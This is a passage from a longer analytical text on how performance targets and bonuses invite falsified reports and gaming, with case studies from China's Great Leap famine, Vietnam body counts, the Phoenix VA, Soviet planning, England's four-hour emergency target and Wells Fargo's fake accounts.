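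The leaders in Beijing knew that officials exaggerated, but not by how much. In November 1958 Tan Zhenlin, the vice-premier in charge of agriculture, told Mao that the national harvest would be 425 million tonnes after allowing for inflated reports, or 375 million at worst. A later recalculation put it at 200 million. Tan could not have corrected the reports accurately without already knowing the true harvest.

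Mao began to worry about what to do with so much grain and proposed sowing less. The area sown fell from 128 million hectares in 1958 to 116 million in 1959, while millions of farm workers moved to industry. The 1959 harvest was about 15% smaller than in 1958, but the state took at least 10% more grain from the countryside and exported a record 4.16 million tonnes. Fan and colleagues estimate about four million famine deaths in 1959 and ten million in 1960.

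Few people dared to correct the figures. In 1958 Mao had forced two of his most senior colleagues, Zhou Enlai and Chen Yun, to confess to excessive caution. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the campaign and its false reports at a meeting in Lushan in 1959, Mao purged him.

Beijing also had almost nothing to check the reports against. The state had closed the private grain markets, so rising prices could not reveal a shortage. Newspapers printed the records, and local officials staged what visiting leaders saw. The national statistics bureau had no field offices of its own. Its director, Xue Muqiao, advised provincial statisticians to report whatever pleased their local leaders but to keep the real figures in case Beijing later asked for them.

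Fan and colleagues used grain transfers to infer what officials knew about the famine. Beijing decided how much grain each province sent away, while provincial officials had some control over how much procured grain went back to villages. In 1959 and 1960, provinces with worse famine returned more grain to their villages, so their officials apparently knew that people were starving. But Beijing did not start to take less from these provinces until 1961, though it had responded much sooner to floods in 1954 and 1956.

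This is good evidence that the provinces knew, but weaker evidence that Beijing didn't. To conclude that Beijing didn't know, we have to assume that Mao would have sent help if he had understood how bad things were, and some historians think he knew more than he admitted. Fan and colleagues themselves mention that a few local officials reported shortages in 1959. Beijing told them to find solutions, and a few months later the officials replied that they had the problem under control.

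### Ambition, old harvests and false reports

False reporting is only one explanation of why the state took so much grain. In *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, Kung and Chen (2011) blamed the career incentives of provincial leaders. Some leaders were alternate members of the Communist Party's Central Committee and could hope to become full members, who had far more status and privilege. Full members had less to hope for, because the next step, the Politburo, was very hard to enter. The excess procurement ratio was about 3% higher in provinces run by alternate members than in those run by full members. Colombia's colonels were in a similar position to the alternate members, because they too could still hope for promotion.

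The American Political Science Review's *Expression of Concern* (2023) warns that errors in the paper on China may make its core findings unreliable, and that the original data are unavailable. *The Emperor Strikes Back* (Kung 2014) compared officials ranked close to the line between alternate and full membership, and found a gap in procurement three times as large as the average gap. This gives the result some support, but Kung also co-wrote the original paper. Both papers also measure how much grain officials delivered, not how much they exaggerated, and an ambitious leader could report the harvest honestly and still take too much of it.

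Meng and colleagues think that the state could have caused a famine even if nobody had lied. They calculate that after procurement in 1959, the countryside still had about 2,300 calories per person per day, nearly three times what people needed to stay alive. So some places must have had far less than others. Surprisingly, death rates were higher where the land produced more food per person.

They blame a procurement rule that was slow to adjust. In their account, Beijing set each region's quota in advance, based on harvests from two or more years earlier, and took a larger share from fertile regions. In their example, two regions and a city each need 100 tons of food. The fertile region normally grows 250 tons and the poorer one 170, and the state takes 106 and 29 to feed the city. If both harvests fall by a fifth, the fertile region grows 200 tons and goes hungry because it has only 94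 left after procurement. The poorer region grows 136 tons and has enough, with 107 left.

Meng and colleagues estimate that this rule accounts for 32 to 43% of the famine deaths. To avoid relying on false harvest figures, they reconstructed production from weather, land and population, and still found the same pattern of deaths. Political zeal doesn't seem to explain the pattern, since fertile provinces pursued the Great Leap no more eagerly than others, and perhaps less. Meng and colleagues accept that exaggerated reports could have raised the quotas further.

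Fan and colleagues reply that the system was not so rigid. They say procurement fell with the harvest in other years and failed to do so only in 1959 and 1960, when Beijing had the wrong figures. They also say the state based quotas on past yields from 1955 to 1957, but switched in 1958 to estimates of the coming harvest, which officials could inflate. If so, false reports affected procurement much more directly than Meng and colleagues suppose.

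The two explanations call for different remedies. If quotas respond too slowly, the state should adjust them after each harvest, but that helps only if the reports are reasonably honest. Suppose the quota is a quarter of the harvest, and the village that grows 200 tonnes reports 300. A quota based on an earlier harvest of 240 tonnes would take 60 and leave 140, while one based on the latest report would take 75 and leave 125. Meng and colleagues suggest that the state may have fixed quotas partly because local leaders then gain less by lying. Before the Great Leap, many local leaders had understated their harvests to keep more grain at home.

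Past harvests probably explain where people died better than false reports do, but false reports probably better explain why Beijing kept exporting grain and reducing the area sown. The officials who collected the grain could see what was left, so neither explanation excuses them.

### What the generals thought of the body count

The American strategy in Vietnam was to kill enemy soldiers faster than the other side could replace them, so the body count was supposed to measure how close the Americans were to winning. Each company's count was added to the totals for its battalion, brigade and division, and a high count made the commander at every level look better.

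In 1974 Douglas Kinnard, a retired general who had become a political scientist, sent a questionnaire to 173 Army generals who had commanded in Vietnam. Nearly two-thirds replied, and he published the results in *The War Managers* (1977). Of those who replied, 61% said the body count was often inflated, and only 2% considered it a valid way to measure progress.

The generals who answered the survey had led headquarters that passed the figures on. They answered anonymously and after the fact, when candour no longer threatened their careers. But the survey didn't measure how much the figures were inflated, and generals who had just failed to win a war may have been happy to blame a statistic.

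Washington had another source in the CIA, where in 1967 the analyst Sam Adams argued from captured documents that the enemy had far more people under arms than the military estimated. A higher figure would have made the attrition strategy look hopeless, and the military command in Saigon resisted it. The CIA eventually accepted a compromise that left the part-time village militias out of the total. A few months later, the enemy attacked cities across South Vietnam in the Tet Offensive.

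### Waiting lists in Phoenix

The US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals and clinics for former soldiers, wanted patients to get appointments within 14 days of the date they asked for. It considered waiting times when deciding managers' bonuses. Many places had too few doctors to meet the target. A scheduling clerk could still appear to meet it by recording the date of the first free appointment as the one the veteran had wanted, so that the computer showed no wait. Other clerks kept veterans off the official electronic list.

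In 2014, after a retired doctor made the practice public, the department's Inspector General checked the records of 226 veterans in Phoenix. The hospital had reported that they waited an average of 24 days for a first primary care appointment, but the average was 115 days. About 1,700 other veterans who needed an appointment were not on the official list. A manager in Washington who relied on that list would have had little reason to send Phoenix more doctors.

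The Inspector General's final report found 28 patients whose care had suffered clinically significant delays. Six of them had died, but the report could not conclude that the delays had caused the deaths. News reports had suggested that as many as 40 veterans died while waiting. The findings are serious, but they don't support that widely repeated account.

Washington had received warnings. In 2010 a senior official circulated a memo listing the tricks schedulers used, and in 2012 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, called the reported waiting times unreliable. But the department kept using those times to judge its managers.

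### How these cases differ from plain lying

A colleague or customer usually discovers a lie at work before it does much harm. A false figure is more dangerous when officials gain by reporting it, suffer for reporting the truth, and know that their superiors can't check it.

The reward alone doesn't corrupt everyone. Jacob and Levitt found no sign of cheating in about 95% of Chicago classrooms. Their method misses some cases, but most teachers were probably honest.

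The penalty for bad news seems to have mattered more in China. Beijing already controlled the grain trade and depended on provincial reports before the Great Leap. But when floods hit Hubei in 1954, the state cut the province's procurement from 1.95 million to 1.5 million tons and sent in another 0.45 million. Officials who reported a disaster could expect help then, but in 1959 they could expect to lose their careers, and the reports mostly stopped.

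A second source of information can expose false reports, even if it is much cruder than an independent audit. In late 1960 Mao asked his own bodyguards to visit their home villages and tell him what they saw. Liu Shaoqi, the second-ranking leader, spent two months of early 1961 in his native Hunan and learned how false the harvest figures had been. The government then cut procurement, imported grain and sent workers back to the fields. Fan and colleagues estimate that famine deaths fell from ten million in 1960 to two million in 1961. In Vietnam and at Veterans Affairs, the people in charge already had warnings from a second source but preferred the original reports.

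## Thresholds, deadlines and the choice of cases

Under the Veterans Affairs target, a veteran who waited 15 days and one who waited 115 counted the same, because both had missed the 14-day limit. A manager with one free appointment therefore had a reason to give it to someone on day 13 rather than to someone who had already waited three months, and could do so without falsifying anything. This incentive comes from how the principal set the target. Similar incentives arise when a principal counts results only up to a fixed date or bases next year's target on this year's results.

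### A bonus paid at 100% of plan

Suppose a firm pays a $1,000 bonus to every worker who makes at least 100 units in a year. Each extra unit takes effort worth $60 to a worker. Without the bonus, Ana would make 80 units, Ben 97 and Carla 120. Ben needs three more, which take $180 worth of effort, so he makes them and stops at 100. Ana would need twenty more, which would take $1,200 worth of effort, so she doesn't try. Carla would get the bonus anyway, so it gives her no reason to make a 121st unit.

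The bonus changes the behaviour only of people who would otherwise have made 84 to 99 units. If the firm lowers the line to 90, it gains ten units from Ana but loses Ben's extra three. Luck makes the range less exact, since a worker at 80 may hope for a good month and one at 102 may fear a bad one, but most of the extra effort still comes from people near the line.

Soviet factory managers worked under a bonus of this kind. In lecture slides, Grigoriadis calls the result the "Micawber effect", after the Dickens character for whom a few pence either way made the difference between happiness and misery.

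A threshold can also affect how a manager treats his staff. A sales manager often has to meet a quota for his team's total sales. If he is just short of it, he has a reason to keep a poor salesperson whom the firm would prefer to replace, perhaps because he would lose that person's sales while the post was empty. Benson (2013), in *Do Agents Game Their Agents' Behavior?*, examined records from 244 firms and compared managers who were close to their quotas with others. He estimated that managers' interest in meeting their own quotas explained 13 to 15% of decisions to retain poor performers or adjust those performers' quotas.

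### Pupils near the pass mark

When a measure counts the people who reach a threshold, the threshold affects who gets help. The No Child Left Behind Act, which became American law in 2002, judged schools largely by the proportion of pupils who passed state tests. A pupil who rose from far below the pass mark to just below it had learned a lot but did not raise the school's pass rate.

In *Left Behind by Design* (2010), Derek Neal and Diane Whitmore Schanzenbach looked for the effects of this in Chicago. They compared pupils who took a test after it began to count with similar pupils who had taken it before. They did this for the new federal law and for the city's 1996 reform, which led some teachers to alter answer sheets. After each reform, reading and maths scores rose noticeably among pupils in the middle of the range, but not among the weakest.

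The pattern of gains varied with how hard the pass mark was to reach, which differed between grades and years. This suggests that teachers were aiming at the pass mark, and that the results weren't just due to the weakest pupils being the hardest to teach. Neal and Schanzenbach had only test scores, so they couldn't see what went on in the classroom, but the sociologist Jennifer Booher-Jennings had watched teachers at a Texas primary school sort pupils into safe cases, hopeless cases and those worth helping, and concentrate on the last group.

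The children in the middle presumably benefited. It is less clear whether the weakest learned less than before or only failed to gain. The bonus in Andhra Pradesh depended on pupils' average improvement, so it gave teachers much less reason to favour some pupils over others.

### Deals at the end of the quarter

Most targets have a deadline. Suppose Ben would make 90 units this year and 110 next year. If he can bring ten units forward, he makes 100 in both years and earns two bonuses instead of one, without making more in total. Ana, once she knows she will miss this year's target, instead has an incentive to hold back finished work until January.

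Paul Oyer found signs of such behaviour across American manufacturing in *Fiscal Year Ends and Nonlinear Incentive Contracts* (1998). To separate it from seasonal changes in sales, such as those at Christmas, he compared firms in the same industry whose fiscal years ended in different months. Sales tended to be higher in the last quarter of a firm's own fiscal year and lower in the first quarter of the next. Oyer attributed this to salespeople and executives whose pay depended on the year's results. Company accounts can't show who shifted the sales or what the shift cost.

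Ian Larkin estimated the cost at one firm, a leading vendor of enterprise software. *The Cost of Comp Plans* (Kwak, 2014) describes such software as large, expensive systems that can take years to sell. Kwak, who had worked at two such companies, thought their sales departments were "governed more by tribal custom" than by anything as sophisticated as the software. The vendor Larkin studied paid its salespeople an accelerating commission, with a rate that rose as they sold more within the quarter.

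For example, suppose the commission rate is 5% on the first $1 million in a quarter and 20% on anything beyond it. A saleswoman has already sold $1 million when a customer offers to sign a $400,000 contract next quarter. If she waits, and this is her first deal of that quarter, she earns $20,000. If she gives the customer a 30% discount to sign now, the price falls to $280,000 but she earns $56,000. After commission, the vendor keeps $224,000 instead of $380,000. It loses $156,000, of which $120,000 goes to the customer and only $36,000 to the saleswoman.

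Larkin (2014), in *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, found that salespeople agreed to significantly lower prices in quarters when they had a financial reason to close a deal. He estimated that the resulting mispricing cost the vendor 6 to 8% of its revenue. He also checked whether the vendor had good reasons to charge some customers less than others, and concluded that this didn't explain the pattern. His estimate isn't the net cost of the commission scheme, because steep commissions may also make salespeople work harder or keep the best of them from leaving. A flat commission rate would at least remove salespeople's reason to offer discounts to get customers to sign a few weeks early.

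### Whom to count, and when

American job-training centres could influence both whose results were measured and when. Under the Job Training Partnership Act of 1982, the federal government funded training for poor and unemployed people, and rewarded local centres partly by the proportion of trainees who had a job when they officially left the programme. A centre could delay that date by keeping someone on its books for up to about three months after the training ended.

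Suppose a training centre needs 60% of its leavers to be in work, and 58 of the 100 people who finished training this year have found jobs. If it keeps five of the jobless on its books until the next programme year, its rate rises to 58 out of 95, or 61%, and it passes. A centre where 70 out of 100 have jobs can instead take another 15 jobless trainees off its books now, still pass with 70 out of 115, or 61%, and start the next year without them. Neither choice changes anyone's prospects of a job.

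In *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives* (2004), Pascal Courty and Gerald Marschke found that centres did time their reports in this way. They concluded that the practice used up resources and made the training less effective.

The centres could also influence their results before training began, by choosing whom to admit. They had money for only a small fraction of the people who qualified, and an applicant who would soon have found work without help was likely to count as a success. Choosing the cases most likely to score well instead of those that most need the service is called cream-skimming.

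The evidence for cream-skimming in job training is mixed. James Heckman, Jeffrey Smith and Christopher Taber studied a centre in Corpus Christi, Texas, and found that caseworkers seemed to prefer the least employable applicants, despite the incentive to avoid them, apparently because they wanted to help the people who needed it most. Heckman, Smith and Carolyn Heinrich later found that the short-term measures hardly predicted how much training raised people's earnings. Those who were likely to score well gained about as much from training as anyone else, so cream-skimming may not have wasted much of it, though it was still unfair to the people it kept out.

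### Soviet factories and the ratchet effect

Soviet factory managers could earn large bonuses for fulfilling their factory's annual plan. The economist Joseph Berliner described their response in *Factory and Manager in the USSR* (1957). As *Factory and Manager in an Era of Reform* (2009) summarises his findings, they hoarded labour and materials, rushed to reach the quota at the end of each plan period ("storming"), and preferred products that were easy to make to those their customers needed.

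Berliner couldn't visit the factories, so he relied on the Soviet press and on interviews with former Soviet citizens stranded in Western Europe after the Second World War, among them army deserters, forced labourers and people who had collaborated with the Germans. They had obvious reasons to speak badly of the system. But according to Berliner's *The Contribution of the Soviet Archives*, his account held up when historians gained access to the Soviet archives. Party inspectors had found the same falsified reports and bribery, and the archives added less about factories than about any higher level of the state. Harrison (2009), in *Forging Success*, also found that false accounting for the value of production had been widespread in some industries at some times.

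The best-known story about Soviet planning has much weaker evidence behind it. In it, a nail factory with a quota for the number of nails makes only tiny ones, so Moscow sets the quota by weight, and the factory makes only huge ones. The story seems to come from a cartoon in the satirical magazine *Krokodil*, usually dated to 1954. A manager shows off a single gigantic nail hanging from a crane. When a worker asks who needs such a nail, the manager replies that this doesn't matter, because it has fulfilled the plan in one go. In 1957 *Newsweek* told a version of the story as fact and placed the factory in Kuibyshev, on the Volga, but no known record shows that it existed.

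Jokes of this sort had official approval, so they are evidence that the authorities knew of the problem. *Time* described another *Krokodil* cartoon, of a man at a water pump filling milk cans marked "100% fulfilled". The problem did occur in less comic forms. The economist Alec Nove wrote in 1977 that Soviet sheet steel was notoriously thick and heavy because planners measured it by the ton.

Managers also had a reason to produce less than they could. Planners based each year's target partly on the previous year's output, so a factory that did very well one year would face a harder plan the next. Economists call holding back output for this reason the ratchet effect. Since managers also received a bonus for reaching 100% of plan, they had good reason to aim for 101% and stop.

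Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, worked out how much a ratchet weakens a reward. In a simple version, a manager earns 100 roubles for each ton above the target, and each year the planner raises the target by half the amount the factory produced above it. An extra ton this year earns the manager 100 roubles, but it raises next year's target by half a ton, which costs him 50 roubles, and the following year's by a quarter of a ton, which costs him 25. The losses continue at 12.5, 6.25 and so on, and eventually add up to 100, so a manager who cared as much about the future as about the present would gain nothing from the extra ton.

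Most people care somewhat less about the future. Let b be the payment per ton, s the share of any excess that the planner adds to the next target, and i the rate at which the manager discounts the future. The payment then has the same effect on him as a payment, with no ratchet, of

b × i / (i + s).

If i is 10% and s is one half, this comes to a sixth of b, so the manager behaves as if an extra ton earned him about 17 roubles. If s is one tenth, it comes to half of b. A manager who expects to move to another factory in December keeps the full 100 roubles and has no reason to hold back output. But he also has little reason to look after the machines, just as Abir's agents had little reason to spare the vines.

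Weitzman took the planner's rule as given. *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983) models a planner who chooses the rule freely each year but knows less than the factory about how much it can produce. A good result then reveals that the factory is efficient, and the planner will want more from it. An efficient factory can avoid this by performing like an inefficient one. The planner might do better by promising never to use what it learns, but managers know it will be tempted to break the promise once it has the figures.

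Capitalist firms have the same difficulty. When new equipment arrives, for instance, nobody knows how fast people can work with it, and workers who work as fast as they can in the first month show management how much it can demand. Bhaskar analyses this problem in *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined*. But workers in these firms can usually leave, whereas a Soviet factory had only one planner. In the experiments reported in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011), people held back substantially when they had no alternative employer, and almost stopped doing so when employers had to compete for workers or workers had to compete for jobs.

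An employer can also weaken the ratchet by taking similar employees' results into account when setting targets. IESE (2015) reports that a five-year study of a large travel company with hundreds of branches found that such targets worked best. Extra sales at one branch then have less effect on that branch's target, so s is smaller.

### The four-hour target in English hospitals

The four-hour target for English emergency departments is one of the most heavily criticised targets and one of the best studied. In 2000 the government announced that these departments should admit, discharge or transfer patients within four hours of arrival. From the end of 2004, hospitals had to do this for 98% of patients, and from November 2010 for 95%. Managers who kept missing the target were likely to lose their jobs. In 2011–12, a hospital that fell below 95% in a given week was also fined about $300 for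 each patient who stayed longer than four hours, when the average payment for treating a patient was $140.

Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood set out the case against such targets in *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006). Some hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring their performance. Some kept patients waiting in ambulances until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours, because the clock didn't start until they came inside. That is bad for the patient and for whoever needs the ambulance next. The reported share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to about 5% by the spring of 2004, but Bevan and Hood complained that nobody had audited the figures well enough to say how much of the improvement was real.

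Doctors' decisions changed too. Computer screens in many departments highlighted patients as their time ran out. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019) quotes a medical student who wrote that names lit up "like a Christmas tree" after three hours. After three and a half, the student wrote, managers appeared and wanted the patient moved anywhere else, even if he was having a heart attack.

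Gruber and his co-authors studied how the four-hour target affected patients, using records of 24.7 million visits to 184 emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013, linked to death records. A graph of how long patients spent in the department has a huge spike just before four hours. False times could produce such a spike, but the last digits of the recorded times suggested that staff had miscoded fewer than 1% of them. Many hospitals also narrowly missed the target and were penalized, which would be unlikely if they could simply have changed the times.

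The target took effect across the whole country at once, and there were no good records of earlier waits, so the researchers had no comparison group. They drew a smooth curve through the parts of the graph far from four hours and used it to estimate what the part near four hours would have looked like without the target. By this estimate, the target cut affected patients' time in the department by an average of 21 minutes, or 8%. Patients who left within four hours only because of the target left 59 minutes sooner.

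Comparing death rates on either side of the four-hour line would have been misleading. Patients who stay longer tend to be more seriously ill, so hurrying some of them out before four hours makes the group that leaves early sicker on average. The researchers calculated the death rate they would expect for this new mix of patients if the target had not affected their care, and compared it with the actual rate. Among the affected patients, 14% fewer died within 30 days than expected. The published version, by Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023), gives the same figure.

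The effect looks smaller over a longer period because many more patients die within a year. *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives*, published by the Institute for Fiscal Studies, where two of the researchers worked, puts the fall in deaths within a year at 0.3 percentage points, from 9% to 8.7%. Because so many people were affected, this would mean about 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13.

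The same study confirms much of the critics' account of distorted decisions. Doctors ordered more tests and admitted more patients to hospital, and the extra patients got so little treatment on the wards that they seem to have been admitted mainly to meet the target. Government payments to hospitals for inpatients rose by roughly 5%. Even so, the institute judged that the cost of saving these lives was broadly in line with the health service's usual benchmark for funding treatments, £20,000 to £30,000 for each additional year of healthy life.

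Extra admissions might have saved lives too, so the researchers compared groups of patients. Waits fell by different amounts for the sickest and the less sick, while admissions rose by similar amounts. Between patients who arrived when the wards were full and those who arrived when they were empty, waits fell by similar amounts but admissions rose by different amounts. Deaths fell more where waits fell more, but not where admissions rose more. In a summary on VoxEU, the researchers acknowledge that this comparison is not causal, though they think it strongly suggests that shorter waits were responsible for the fall in deaths.

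The main estimate depends on two assumptions. The first is that the patients whom staff hurried through were typical of those who would otherwise have stayed past four hours. The researchers tested this with characteristics that the target couldn't alter, such as age, and found little difference. Ruling out that staff chose patients by something the records don't contain, such as how ill they looked, is harder. The second assumption is that hurrying some patients took no care away from those who left well before the deadline or long after it. A threshold gives hospitals a reason to shift care in this way, because a patient who has already waited seven hours has missed the target whatever staff do. The researchers reported evidence against such a shift. Their records would still leave out time spent in an ambulance outside, since the clock started when a patient entered the department.

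People gamed the target, as Bevan and Hood say, but it probably still saved lives, because long waits in emergency departments seem to be dangerous in themselves. A separate study of more than five million patients in England, reported in Scimex's *When emergency department wait times exceed 5 hours, more people die*, found one extra death within 30 days for every 82 patients whose admission was delayed by six to eight hours. The study was observational, and sicker patients may wait longer because they are harder to find beds for, which could explain some of the extra deaths. Australia adopted its own four-hour rule, and a study of 16 hospitals there found less overcrowding, but Open Forum reports that the effect on deaths within 30 days is still unsettled.

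## Targets passed down through a company

In English hospitals, the four-hour target passed unchanged from ministers to managers to junior doctors. Companies more often change the measure at each level. Owners want the firm to be worth a lot in the long run, but they can't observe that yet, so they judge executives on this quarter's earnings or the share price. The executives can't tell how much a division is adding to future earnings, so they judge its head on a ratio, such as products per customer. She can't hold a branch clerk responsible for a ratio, so she gives him a daily sales target.

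Even if each measure is a decent stand-in for the one above it, the last can be a poor stand-in for what the owners want. In the model of the best piece rate, the share of the possible surplus that a reward can capture is the square of the cosine of the angle between the goal and the measure. Suppose each of the three measures is 30 degrees off from whatever is above it. The share for a single step is ¾. If each measure deviates in a new direction, three steps leave ¾ × ¾ × ¾, or about 42%. If all three deviate in the same direction, the angles add up to 90 degrees and the clerk's work is worth nothing to the owners. Errors can also cancel out, but that is less likely when every measure in the chain favours the same thing, such as results that appear quickly.

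The division head may know that the clerk's target is bad. But if a useless sale raises her ratio as much as a useful one, correcting the target will lower that ratio, which her own pay depends on. The owners would want her to correct it, but they seldom see what a clerk has to do each day.

### Executives and the quarter's earnings

In *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) surveyed 401 financial executives at the top of their companies and interviewed another 20 in depth. Most thought outsiders cared more about earnings, especially earnings per share, than about any other measure, including cash flow. A majority said they would avoid starting a project worth more than it cost if starting it meant missing the consensus forecast for the current quarter's earnings.

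Suppose investors expect a firm with 100 million shares to earn $1.00 a share this quarter, and it is on course to earn $1.01. A training programme would cost $3 million now and bring in later income worth $5 million today. If we ignore tax, the programme would cut this quarter's earnings to 98 cents a share. An executive who cancels it meets the forecast but costs the shareholders $2 million.

Graham and colleagues report that 78% of executives in the same survey admitted to sacrificing long-term value to keep earnings smooth. The executives also preferred changing business operations to making accounting choices that the rules allowed. This is worse for the owners, because an accounting choice affects only the timing of reported profit, while cancelling a project gives up any profit it would have earned. Salespeople who give discounts to close a deal before the quarter ends make a similar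 trade-off on a smaller scale.

People have little reason to invent such an admission, so I think the 78% is good evidence that the practice was common. It doesn't measure how much value each executive gave up. In a follow-up paper, *Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal concluded that companies striving to hit earnings targets destroyed more value than the high-profile frauds of the time, but a survey of attitudes is a weak basis for a total in dollars. In the executives' defence, they expected the share price to fall severely if they missed a target, and a shareholder who planned to sell the next month would have wanted them to avoid that.

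### Products per household at Wells Fargo

The chain of targets at Wells Fargo, an American bank, is easier to follow than most because its directors and then federal prosecutors reconstructed it after a scandal. From at least 2000, the bank published a "cross-sell" ratio, the number of accounts and other products per household among its retail customers. The ratio was worth watching because a family with its checking account, mortgage and credit card at one bank probably brings in more money and is less likely to leave. Executives told investors that the ratio's growth proved their strategy was working, according to the Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, which Wells Fargo accepted as true in a 2020 settlement. The growth also affected some executives' pay.

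One of these executives was Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the Community Bank, the division that contained the branches. She and her head of planning, Matthew Raphaelson, were responsible for the division's yearly sales goals. People in the division called these goals "50/50 plans" because its leaders expected only half the regions to meet them, according to Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), which four of the bank's independent directors oversaw. The division then split the goals among regions and branches. Managers received daily and monthly rankings, and employees could check their own scorecards at any hour. In early 2012, a banker could earn an extra $250 for the quarter by averaging about nine qualifying sales a day, $500 by averaging eleven, or $800 by averaging thirteen.

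These are small sums to commit fraud for, and the employees the bank caught rarely mentioned them. They talked about managers who pressed them for sales all day and about what would happen if they fell short. They had an obvious reason to blame their bosses, but the directors found other evidence that supported their account. Fear can easily outweigh a bonus this small. If missing the goal adds two percentage points to a banker's risk of losing a $30,000-a-year job, it costs him $600 in expected pay, more than twice the lowest bonus. The incentive was therefore much stronger than the bonuses alone.

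### How bankers made the numbers

Some bankers sold people, including their own relatives, accounts they didn't need. One branch manager had a husband with 21 accounts, an adult daughter with 18 and a teenage daughter with 24. Other bankers opened accounts without asking, forged the customer's signature, or made up a PIN to activate a debit card the customer hadn't requested. Persuading a customer to take a pointless second account is closer to proxy failure, while forging a signature is plainly corruption, but both counted equally toward the day's sales.

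The bank did try to measure quality by tracking the share of new accounts into which customers had put more than a trivial amount of money. This share fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012. From 2010, district managers could lose part of their incentive pay if their share was under 85%. The head of the Arizona region told one of her managers to stay above the bank's minimum of 87.5%, but also reminded him of the "opportunity costs of 100% funded accounts", meaning that a branch where every new account had money in it was probably missing sales.

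Other employees met the quality standard by moving the minimum deposit from a customer's existing account into the unauthorised one, a practice the bank later called "simulated funding". The bank also surveyed customers about the service, so some employees entered false phone numbers for people who might complain. In one branch, a manager and her staff falsified at least 192 customers' numbers. These bankers could satisfy all the measures at once by falsifying the records, so they didn't have to trade one off against another, unlike the staff Ridgway worried about.

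The company also set new goals by adding to past sales, which included worthless accounts. Suppose a branch opens 1,000 accounts in a year, and customers want 800 of them. If the next year's goal is 5% higher and demand stays the same, the branch has to open 1,050 accounts, and the number of unwanted ones rises by 25%, from 200 to 250. Regional leaders pointed this out to their superiors, who rarely took it into account when setting goals.

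The daily sales count was a poor proxy even for the ratio that executives cared about. A banker got credit for opening an account that met the rules, but the bank usually closed unfunded accounts within 90 days, which removed them from the ratio. When consultants for the directors of Wells Fargo recalculated the ratio without unfunded accounts, suspected cases of simulated funding or possibly unauthorised credit cards, it fell by at most 0.04 in any quarter. The ratio had been 6.16 at the end of 2013.

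The Department of Justice nevertheless called the effect of unused and unauthorised products on the ratio "substantial". The two findings are compatible, because the prosecutors also counted products that customers had agreed to and then ignored. An unused debit card could stay in the ratio for up to four years. Senior leaders calculated that as many as 10% of the products in the ratio had gone unused during the previous year, which would be about 0.6 products per household.

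The growth that investors watched was even less reliable. In 2013 the cross-sell ratio rose by 0.11. The bank gained 0.04 of this by starting to count accounts for sending money abroad, without disclosing the change, and the other 0.07 came from an increase in products that had been inactive for at least a year. It then told investors that cross-sell had reached a record.

### Why the warnings changed so little

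An internal investigator warned in 2004 that cases of employees gaming the sales system had risen from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680 that year. The Department of Justice's *Wells Fargo Agrees to Pay $3 Billion* recounts that one investigator called the problem a "growing plague" in 2004 and another wrote the next year that it was "spiraling out of control". Tolstedt understood the danger too. In a 2004 email to John Stumpf, who became chief executive in 2007, she wrote that banks were "asking for trouble" when they gave away second accounts and then rewarded staff on daily sales alone.

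By 2012 several regional leaders were regularly telling her division's leadership that the goals were too high and led to junk accounts and misconduct. Some wanted the bank to stop rewarding staff for selling a second checking account to someone who already had one. Senior leaders mistook these objections for an attempt to negotiate easier goals. The mistake was understandable, since a manager who wants an easier target will say the current one is harmful whether or not it is. But the leaders could have tested the claim against the falling share of funded accounts, which they already tracked.

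They also feared losing good sales along with the bad. Many of the directors' witnesses said Raphaelson told regional leaders that it was acceptable to sell ten low-quality accounts to get one good one. Colleagues had another explanation for Tolstedt's reluctance. When the division's risk officer wondered in 2012 why Tolstedt was preparing a plan "that we know isn't attainable", the head of deposit products replied that Tolstedt was "backed up against the wall due to the cross-sell metric". This is the clearest evidence that a target at one level produced a bad target at the level below, but it is a colleague's guess at Tolstedt's motives, and she declined, on her lawyers' advice, to give the directors an interview.

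The number of dismissals reassured the bank's leaders. In 2013 Stumpf learned that the Community Bank was firing about 1,000 people a year, or 1% of its staff, for sales misconduct, and concluded that the other 99% were behaving properly. Raphaelson found it "mind boggling" that the figure was so low. But the bank could fire only the people it caught. If it caught one offender in five, 5% of the staff would have been cheating in any given year.

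The trend should also have worried them. Between the second quarter of 2007 and the end of 2013, dismissals and resignations over sales misconduct rose from 61 a quarter to 447, and quadrupled relative to the number of employees. A few dishonest people would explain this rise only if the bank had become steadily worse at hiring. Misconduct fell after 2013, when the bank slowed the growth of its goals. The bank also tightened its controls at about the same time, so we can't tell how much each change contributed.

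In May 2015 the board's risk committee asked how many people had been dismissed across the whole Community Bank, and management's presentation gave a figure of 230. The true number for 2014 alone was 1,327. The directors say they learned only in September 2016 that the bank had dismissed about 5,300 people since 2011, almost all of them from the branches. The directors had an interest in presenting themselves as misinformed, and American Banker's *Report that cleared Wells Fargo board of misconduct gets a second look* points out that the law firm behind their investigation was also defending them in a shareholder lawsuit over the same scandal. Readers therefore have good reason to be wary of how the investigation's report divides the blame between managers and directors. This concern matters less for its account of what happened in the branches, most of which the bank also admitted to prosecutors.

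### What the false accounts earned and cost

In September 2016 the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published Wells Fargo's own estimate that employees had opened 1,534,280 deposit accounts and submitted about 565,000 credit card applications that customers may not have authorised (CFPB, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Fines Wells Fargo $100 Million*, 2016). A year later the bank extended the search back to 2009 and forward to September 2016, and raised the total to about 3.5 million accounts. Analysts had to infer from account records whether a customer had agreed, so some of these accounts were probably genuine. But the misconduct had begun by 2002, and the search left out the years before 2009.

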